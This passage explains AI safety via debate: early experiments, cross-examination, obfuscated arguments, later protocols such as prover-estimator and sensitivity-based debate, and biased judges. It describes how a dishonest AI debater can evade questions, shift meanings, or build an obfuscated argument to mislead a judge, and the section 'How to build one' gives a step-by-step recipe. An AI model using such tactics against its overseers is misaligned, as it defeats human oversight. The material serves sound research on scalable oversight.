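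The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They had first planned to test whether debate beat simpler methods by a statistically detectable margin. They chose the stricter target because honesty is supposed to have a large, systematic advantage, and a small improvement wouldn't show that.

In the early debates, people exchanged free text, and the method didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters evaded questions. For example, when an honest debater asked whether an answer would still hold for an iceberg of uneven density, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

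The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Barnes and Christiano later added a small points penalty for choosing the next subject. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover the points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater who keeps steering the debate towards sound claims loses them.

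### Shifting meanings

Short claims are often ambiguous, and liars took advantage of this. Suppose a liar says there are five primes up to 10, because three are no larger than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. There are only four, and the liar has counted 5 twice. If the opponent objects to the double counting, the liar can say that "between" excludes 5. If the opponent instead objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, the liar can say that it includes 5. In the physics debates, liars did this with "the iceberg", which sometimes included the air bubble inside it and sometimes didn't.

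Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning suits the part now in dispute. If it answers that "between" excludes 5, the opponent attacks the claim about two primes, and if it answers that "between" includes 5, the opponent attacks the total. A dishonest debater that answers at random will contradict itself when the opponent repeats the question.

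Saving a copy of a debater is easy with an AI system but impossible with a person. In the experiments, a debater who got an unexpected answer could instead take the debate back to the point where an unclear term first appeared, and the other debater then had to settle what the term meant.

Cross-examination also extends the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. In the proof for PSPACE, Alice states the full contents of a computer's memory halfway through a calculation. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can only describe it loosely, and her description can mean one thing for the first half of the calculation and another for the second. With cross-examination, Bob can commit her to one version by asking a copy of her about individual bits. Debate can then settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long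 and take exponential time to check. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that without friction the distances must be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to suggest that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify which step failed, and under the rules an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

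A judge might still have preferred the point about perpetual motion. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on judges weighing two large arguments against each other, because they expected this to work badly in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Only a few of its steps are wrong, but they are enough to make it fail. Neither debater knows which steps these are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

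Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as with a sound argument. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed would then be 50.3 per cent confident that it was sound. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have a 50 per cent chance of finding the error.

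Some long arguments are much easier to test. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument can be false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks have about a 65 per cent chance of finding an error when it is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find an error if its conclusion were false, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

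### The example of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge to code-breakers. They ask whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says yes. It runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. It then defends the test with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma guarantees the test's result.

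The liar says no, picks a number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could always tell which, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. So if it can't factor the number, it has to guess. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 ranges and at most two contain a factor, so the honest debater will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

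The liar can likewise claim that the proof of the primality test contains a mistake it can't locate. The judge hears each debater insist that the other's argument has an error somewhere.

The example works only if the debaters can't factor RSA-2048. A debater that could would name the factors, and the example would need a harder problem. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number from the same series, found in September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists this as the public record and estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder by the same method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the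 cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times had already reported that the findings don't break encryption with keys of this size.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this liar would cause trouble for debate. The proof behind the primality test is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater could explain to the judge that the liar would have found a mistake if there were one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like the liar's. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments that don't look unusual, which they thought they could construct for every physics question they had studied.

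### How to build one

In their recipe, the liar starts with a claim related to the question. The claim is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be strong enough to support the false answer if the judge accepts it. The liar argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

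A version in formal logic shows how this spreads the error out. Let F be a false claim, such as that the water level falls when the ice cube melts. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, such as that it rained in Paris on 1 May 1700, though a real liar would choose something relevant. The liar then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). The second claim is false exactly when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if it rained, and the first is false if it didn't. The honest debater can't tell which to attack without knowing whether it rained.

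The liar can then use another unsettled statement, B, to replace A with the claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It can use a third, C, to split A ⇒ F in the same way. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false.

| A | The other statement that matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
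| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, each of the four claims has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

The liar doesn't know which claim is false either, so cross-examination doesn't help. A copy of the liar can answer every question consistently without revealing the error, and letting the honest debater see the liar's internal computations wouldn't reveal it.

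### What limited debaters can verify

An honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument even before a perfect judge, who would recognise the error if the debater could point to it. This breaks the assumption that both debaters play optimally. An idealised judge with unlimited time could still reach the right verdict by checking every step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that expanding the whole debate would expose the argument as false, but a debate with limited computation might not.

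More capable debaters don't necessarily solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Each round of splitting doubles the number of steps an opponent may have to search, so a liar can lengthen an argument faster than the opponent can check it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the honest debater can't do better than random guessing.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by exploring small parts of it. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and can make random choices while checking, as long as he has only a small chance of reaching the wrong verdict. MA is therefore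 like NP with randomness allowed in the checking, and most computer scientists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

This limit exists because an honest debater may have to check every step to find a single error. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the computing budget allows that, the debaters could just write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to follow, but those arguments might have to be short compared with the amount of computation used in training.

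This is a serious restriction because experts are often right to be confident in conclusions that they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. They may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on experience. An AI system may similarly rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could dispute one of the figures. Barnes told AXRP that this is unrealistic, because neither debater would remember how well the rule had worked on particular parts of the data.

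### Telling sound arguments from obfuscated ones

Judges need some way to tell obfuscated arguments from sound long ones. If they accept every long argument that nobody has refuted, liars will win with obfuscated ones. Rejecting all long arguments would prevent this, but honest debaters would then lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

An argument's length isn't enough to show that it is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees for two of their physics problems, and each tree had more than 20 claims while still far from complete. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion, just as in a dishonest tree.

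A judge might instead distrust an argument that doesn't match how the debater reached its answer. But honest debaters would often fail this test too, because they have to replace their shortcuts and intuitions with steps the judge can follow.

A better idea is to ask whether the opponent would have found an error if there were one, as the honest debater does in the RSA example. Suppose the judge knows that an opponent finds 95 per cent of the errors in arguments of a certain kind. If the judge starts at even odds and the opponent searches but finds no error, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the argument. But if the opponent finds only 1 per cent of errors, the odds barely change. So the debaters would have to convince the judge of how good the opponent is at finding errors, and the liar will claim that any error in its own argument would have been easy to find. Barnes and Christiano note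 that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

A reader of their post suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. But a debater's suspicion may rest on experience that it can't put into an argument. Barnes said on AXRP that a messy argument in mechanics might look suspicious to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

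*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing the debater directly. Suppose Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy wrongly says that a range has no factor, Bob can prove the error because he knows the factors. If the copy admits that it can't tell, this suggests that Alice couldn't tell about RSA-2048 either.

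This works only if Bob can create problems that look like the original and whose answers he knows. He can do this with prime factors, but not with some cryptographic puzzles, because creating a suitable puzzle together with its solution is too hard. The judge also needs a reason to think that the test problem and the original are about equally difficult, and according to the post's discussion, nobody knew how to define this usefully.

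Barnes suggested in a comment on the post that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances we can learn to recognise. The liar has to spread the chance of error over many steps without contradicting itself. This is easy when the argument is about prime factors, but she thinks it may often be hard.

It is also unclear how often a trained debater would use such arguments. Barnes told AXRP that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can produce them. The team had constructed and examined some examples, and judged that a debater could get good at making them with practice. The example in formal logic shows that obfuscated arguments exist, but in practice a liar also needs claims that sound relevant and have roughly even odds of being true. The tactic is less clearly useful in free-text debates, because liars have easier ones, such as evading questions.

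## Protocols that limit obfuscated arguments

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require that debater to point to a flaw that nobody can find. One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument, so that Bob can find any flaw by reading it. Two later protocols let Bob win without finding the flaw. Under all of these remedies, some true conclusions become impractical or impossible to defend.

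### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one. A person could judge each step, so Bob can go through them in order and predict what a person would conclude about each. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, he finds it within 1,000 predictions.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than T. This is enough to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Theorem 1 assumed that the honest debater also had unlimited computing power. For reasoning that people could check in full, the new result comes close to proving the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

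When steps are random or judges disagree, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K<sup>2</sup>, where K measures how far small errors in Alice's predictions can move the conclusion. If no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K points. For reasoning with a million steps, the method therefore saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000. Even when K is 1, the protocol as published would have the judge collect roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step, so the theorem is useful for showing how the number of answers grows but not for planning an experiment.

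The honest side wins at least three-fifths of these debates, and developers can make the result more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

Doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than Theorem 1 because the complete argument has to be short enough for Alice to write down. In a PSPACE problem, such as who wins a long game, the complete argument may be exponentially long. Alice can still come up with the argument herself. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she could propose a plan for reviewing the studies, justify the plan and carry it out, and Bob could dispute any line of her argument.

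Even an argument that Alice could write down in principle may be too long in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that proposes a change to a large program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can follow, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000 steps, so the full explanation has a million. Alice could instead write out her original 1,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But this allows obfuscated arguments again, because she can fill the original 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can verify, one of which is false. Bob would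 need all million steps to find the false one.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shortcut and makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The rules, slightly simplified, are as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks her answer is to be right. Alice receives a small reward in proportion to that probability.
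2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks her claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, taking into account how the parts depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
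5. Alice picks one part, and the debaters repeat the process on that part for higher stakes. At the end, a person judges the last part, and this judgement replaces Bob's new probability in the scoring.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion no chance of being true and each step a 99 per cent chance. These estimates are consistent, because one wrong step is enough to defeat the conclusion. Alice must pick a step and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says it is too high.

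Hiding the flaw therefore no longer helps Alice. She could exploit Bob's uncertainty only if she knew something about the steps that he didn't. The proof rules this out by letting Bob consult copies of Alice, so he can use whatever she knows. The guarantee might fail if Alice were a much stronger system whose knowledge Bob couldn't use.

Most obfuscated arguments won't have such a simple pattern, so the paper gives a general way to construct Bob's estimates. He starts by treating every combination of true and false parts as equally likely. If Alice can distinguish his estimates from the truth, he adjusts them, and after a limited number of adjustments she no longer can. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, and training would still have to find him.

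Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, he has 1,024 combinations of true and false to consider, and with 100 parts he has about 10<sup>30</sup>. The general result therefore requires Alice to break claims into a small, fixed number of parts.

### Stability

Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose that all 100 steps are right and the conclusion is true, but Bob assigns the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.99. Alice can gain only 0.01, because Bob has spread one large error over 100 steps. The table compares her rewards if the stakes quadruple each round, which makes the opening reward worth up to 1/16, or 0.0625.

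| Alice's steps | Bob's probability for the conclusion | Bob's probability for each step | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is wrong | 0% | 99% | 0 |
| All are right | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 |
| All are right | 0% | 99% | 0.01 |

Because the game is zero-sum, Bob does better by denying the true conclusion than by accepting it.

To prevent this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires an honest Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot produce a large error about the whole. The chain of 100 steps was not stable, because errors of one percentage point about each step produced an error of 100 points about the conclusion. Formally, if each of Bob's probabilities for the parts is off by less than ε, the probability of the claim must change by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ at 1/2, so errors shrink by at least half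 at each level. An appendix allows ρ to be greater than 1, in which case errors may grow by up to a factor of ρ at each level.

If the argument is stable, Bob cannot deny a true claim without being badly wrong about at least one part of the argument. Alice picks that part. If Bob then gives honest estimates for its pieces, they contradict his earlier estimate and he is penalised for the difference. If he keeps lying, he is eventually penalised when a person judges the last part. The stakes rise so that this penalty outweighs everything he gained earlier.

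In the software example, Alice could make her case stable by supplying many tests of the code. Bob might doubt any one test, but together they would still show that the program probably works. If she instead submits code that neither debater understands, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest Alice with an unstable argument may receive too little reward for training to encourage her, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain by hiding a flaw.

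### An average guarantee and a weak equilibrium

The paper proves that if stable arguments exist for almost all the questions, and Alice can answer every question that comes up in them, then at equilibrium she answers more than 1 − 4ε of the original questions correctly. With ε at 0.01, this is more than 96 per cent.

This guarantee holds only on average. In the example with one wrong step, Alice gains a little in 99 debates and loses a lot in the hundredth. The reward from a single debate is therefore weak evidence about who was right. Over many debates, Alice can still learn that lying doesn't raise her average reward.

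The result also concerns a weak kind of equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best response to it. The proof constructs a suitable Bob for each dishonest strategy Alice might choose, but it doesn't show that any single Bob defeats them all, just as no move in rock-paper-scissors beats every other even though each can be beaten.

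Bob therefore has to keep up with Alice as she changes during training. The paper recommends updating him several times for each update to her, so that she always learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first attempt to train language models on this game.

### Checking a part at random

Li and colleagues' protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* drops the probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule, such as majority vote, for how the parts determine the claim. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the parts, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random from a distribution that the protocol prescribes, and the debate continues on that part. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, Alice wins if her answer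 matches the person's.

Li and colleagues return to the AI agent that carries out a social science project. Suppose the agent, Alice, says that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice then needs 50 such papers.

Alice says that two-thirds of the papers, or 66, support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has slightly more than a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. Ten independent picks would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad or have an opinion about any of them.

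Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If she lied about even one, her conclusion would be false, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol instead lets him point out that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose someone reverses Alice's conclusion by changing a random selection of her answers, chosen so that the highest chance of any one answer changing is as low as possible. Fractional block sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance. With 66 supporting papers, they must change 17, so each has a 17/66 chance of being changed and the sensitivity is 66/17, or a little under 4. With 50 supporting papers, they need to change only one, so the sensitivity is 50. If a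 conclusion requires all n of its parts to be true, its sensitivity is n.

For the formal definition, let f be the rule that combines n answers into a conclusion, and let x be Alice's list of answers. A set B of answers is a sensitive block if changing every answer in B changes the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight w<sub>B</sub> of at least zero, so that for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity of f at x is the largest possible total weight:

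fbs<sub>x</sub>(f) = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, subject to w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0 for every B and Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every i.

This optimisation problem is a linear program, so it has a second problem associated with it, called its dual, which has the same optimal value. The dual assigns a weight t<sub>i</sub> of at least zero to each answer instead of to each block. It minimises the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1.

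The dual also provides Bob's strategy, which is to pick each part with a probability proportional to its weight. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. Their total weight is therefore at least 1. The weights of all the parts add up to the sensitivity, ρ, so Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ.

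### What repeated debates cost

A debate usually goes through several levels before it reaches something a person can judge. For example, a paper may support the assumption only if most of its analyses are sound, and those analyses may depend on further claims. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a lie at each of d levels, his chance of following it to the end is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Developers can raise the chance of catching Alice by repeating the debate about ρ<sup>d</sup> times, plus some extra repetitions for greater certainty. Checking the whole tree would mean judging q<sup>d</sup> claims, where q is the number of parts in each split. The table uses a sensitivity of 4 and 99 parts per split.

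| Levels | Minimum chance that one debate catches the lie | Debates for a 99% chance | Claims at the bottom of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 17 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 1,177 | 96,059,601 |

The saving is large, but the number of debates still quadruples with each level, so ten levels would take millions. If every part of every claim had to be true, the sensitivity would be 99 and repeated debates would save nothing.

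Doubly-efficient debate needs fewer human judgements in this example, because Bob could point to a false claim and the judge would check only that one. But the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level tree, whereas in the protocol of Li and colleagues they never look at most of the tree.

### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if a player can't do better with any other, whatever the opponent does. When Alice is right and has a breakdown that isn't too sensitive, she wins every debate by answering honestly. When she is wrong, Bob's prescribed method gives him the same minimum chance of catching her whatever she says. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, he doesn't have to adapt to her strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also applies to each question, rather than to an average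 over many.

Honesty can still give only a small advantage in a single debate. At three levels, a skilled liar could win 63 of 64 debates, while an honest Alice with a suitable argument would win all 64. Detecting that difference reliably would take many training debates.

### Why no black-box protocol does much better

The limit that Li and colleagues prove for black-box protocols holds even when Bob is honest and works with the judge, and both can see Alice's entire tree and question her as much as they like. If every claim in a tree of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge still need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements to decide reliably whether the conclusion is true. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so he can't avoid the limit by doing the checking himself.

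The proof starts with a checking method that uses m judgements. High sensitivity means that many different sets of answers would each reverse the conclusion if flipped. The method can't examine all of these sets often, so it examines at least one with probability at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. In a second world where the human judges give the opposite answers on that set alone, the right conclusion is different. But unless the method examines that set, it receives the same answers in both worlds and must give the same verdict.

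With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, any method that is right 99 per cent of the time in both worlds needs at least 63 judgements. The protocol of Li and colleagues uses 293, so there is little room for improvement. The bound assumes that each claim at the bottom of the tree raises a different question, because otherwise one answer could settle many claims.

Other methods in complexity theory get past such limits by examining how a computation works. Researchers could only apply these methods to human judgement if they could read its code, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They suggest that a weaker assumption about how people judge might help, or that a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

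### Whether robust arguments need a second debater

If a conclusion holds even when some of the answers behind it are wrong, a judge may not need two debaters to check it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. A false result therefore requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong, so the judge can expect to find a wrong one by checking about 1/ε answers at random, or about 100 if ε is 1 per cent.

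The system must not be able to change its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restoring the system to a saved earlier state before each question, so that it can't remember the previous ones. They tested the method with a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The method needed a median of about 76 classifier answers to check computations that used up to 67 million such answers.

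Both papers object that debate must assume that one debater is truthful. This is a fair criticism of proofs that simply give the judge an honest debater. But in the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, which is a reason to expect it, although training still has to produce it. The method of Chen and colleagues checks a single system instead, but according to Li and colleagues it requires an explicit description of the computation in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can work out her breakdown as she goes.

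Chen and colleagues explain that a single system isn't enough when the result depends on every answer being right, because the judge would have to check them all. A second debater helps most in these cases, provided it can find the wrong answer.

### Robust arguments and the reflective verdict

An idealised judge with unlimited time could check every claim in the tree, so it would not matter to this judge whether 66 of 99 papers supported the conclusion or only 50. The margin matters a great deal when debaters have limited computing power. Debate can lead the actual judge to the reflective verdict if the arguments for it still hold despite some errors at every level. But debate offers no such guarantee if the verdict depends on a long chain of claims that must all be true, because Bob can win by objecting to the chain's sensitivity to error even when the conclusion is true.

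Developers could allow more sensitive arguments, but they would need to run more debates. Catching a single error in a chain of 1,000 links would take on the order of 1,000 debates, each checking a randomly chosen link. They could instead have Alice write the chain out in full, as in doubly-efficient debate, if she can explain every link to a person.

Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject sensitive arguments when each part depends on imprecise human judgement. If a person has a 99 per cent chance of being right about each of 100 links, and the errors are independent, they have only a 37 per cent chance of being right about all of them. This gives the actual judge a reason to be cautious, but an idealised judge might make no such errors. Some true conclusions are also sensitive by nature. If a proposal passes by 50 votes to 49, it is true that it passed, even though one miscounted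 vote would change the result.

### How many questions have robust arguments

Adding evidence can sometimes make a sensitive argument robust. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a stable version of an argument exists if enough independent evidence supports each human judgement in it. Suppose each piece of evidence supports the correct answer two-thirds of the time. The majority of 99 independent pieces will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if all 99 repeat the same source, the majority will be right only two-thirds of the time.

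The protocol can't check whether evidence is independent, so the judge has to know this some other way. This also weakens the safety guarantee, because if developers use majority votes to make an argument stable and the evidence turns out not to be independent, the new argument may have a different answer from the original. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, which also helps only if the answers don't all contain the same mistake.

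Barnes later discussed the problem with the researchers who published prover-estimator debate. She was impressed by the formal work, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought that rejecting obfuscated arguments had always been easy and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that resemble them. She also doubted that the new protocol solved her original examples. One reply was that the result should matter to the many people who had not realised that obfuscated arguments threaten only a protocol's usefulness.

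Barnes hoped the problem would be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because there is usually a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence. But she could easily think of exceptions. For example, a system might learn to translate between two languages by reading large amounts of text in each, without seeing any translations. It could be right about what a sentence means without having a short argument for it.

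She also hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, the debaters can't tell which range contains a factor, but they understand enough mathematics to judge quickly whether a lemma behind the primality test is true. A protocol that detected this difference could accept some long, sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues later made a similar suggestion about using Bob's own problem-solving ability, but nobody has yet designed such a protocol.

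Both sides of the exchange wanted more experiments with people. One proposal was to ask whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses a certain other theorem, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters would have to argue about which proof a textbook would probably use, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

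## Biased and persuadable judges

Every protocol so far ends with a person judging one last claim, and most of the proofs assume that the person judges it correctly, but real judges sometimes get it wrong. They may hold a prior belief that no argument shifts. A confident tone or a long speech may persuade them, whatever they believed before. They may also consistently make the same mistake on a certain kind of question, which a debater can learn to exploit in training.

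### The threshold model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A good judge can follow arguments they couldn't have thought of and check them against facts they can look up, so debate gives them better answers than they would reach alone. A judge with a strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may accept misleading evidence and then reject any explanation of why it is misleading. With such a judge, a debater does best by telling lies that support what the judge already believes.

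Irving and Askell expect debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability and to fail for judges below it. They call this only an intuition, and they don't know whether people are above or below the threshold.

A simple model shows how a threshold could arise. An honest debater and a liar take turns speaking for five rounds, with the liar speaking last in each. Each debater has two possible replies at every turn. A perfect judge would side with the honest debater in every possible debate, but the actual judge rules wrongly in a random subset of them. Both debaters know which debates the judge would get wrong.

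Let p be the chance that the judge rules correctly at any given ending. In the last round, a reply by the honest debater is safe only if the judge would rule correctly after either of the liar's two answers, which has probability p<sup>2</sup>. The honest debater has two possible replies and needs at least one to be safe, so it wins with probability 1 − (1 − p<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. Using this result as the new p gives its chance of winning one round earlier, and repeating the step gives its chance at the start of the debate. If the honest debater has only one reply at each turn, the formula for each round is p<sup>2</sup> instead.

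| Judge is right at an ending | Honest side wins with two replies per turn | Honest side wins with one reply per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Almost never |
| 60% | 46% | Almost never |
| 70% | 98% | Almost never |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 3% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 72% |

When the honest side has two sound replies to choose from, the threshold for the judge's accuracy is about 62 per cent. Longer debates increasingly favour the honest side above that threshold and the liar below it. When the honest side has only one sound reply, the liar can steer towards any of 32 endings and wins if the judge would get even one of them wrong. This lets the liar win more than a quarter of debates even when the judge is right 99 per cent of the time. The accuracy the judge needs therefore depends on how many sound arguments the honest side has. Irving and Askell also warn that the threshold may vary so much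 between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

The model's assumption that the judge's mistakes are random is optimistic, because a bias makes the judge wrong about a whole group of related claims. If a judge who distrusts statistics rejects one statistical argument, a second one will not help.

One response is to look for better judges. Irving and Askell compare this to Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope to find or train similar "superjudges" for debate. But researchers can identify good judges only on questions with known answers, and those judges may not be as good on the questions developers need debate to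 answer.

### Pointing out a bias

Debate might also improve the judge. Irving and Askell think a judge who is biased "but willing to adjust once those biases are revealed" could still produce unbiased debates, because one debater will usually gain by revealing the bias.

To correct a judge's mistake, the honest debater has to know what the judge is thinking. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about whether two classes of problems in complexity theory, PP and BPP, are probably equal. A layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't notice it. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions during the debate. AI debaters trained on thousands of verdicts might learn a judge's habits much better than these debaters did, but the liar would learn them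 too.

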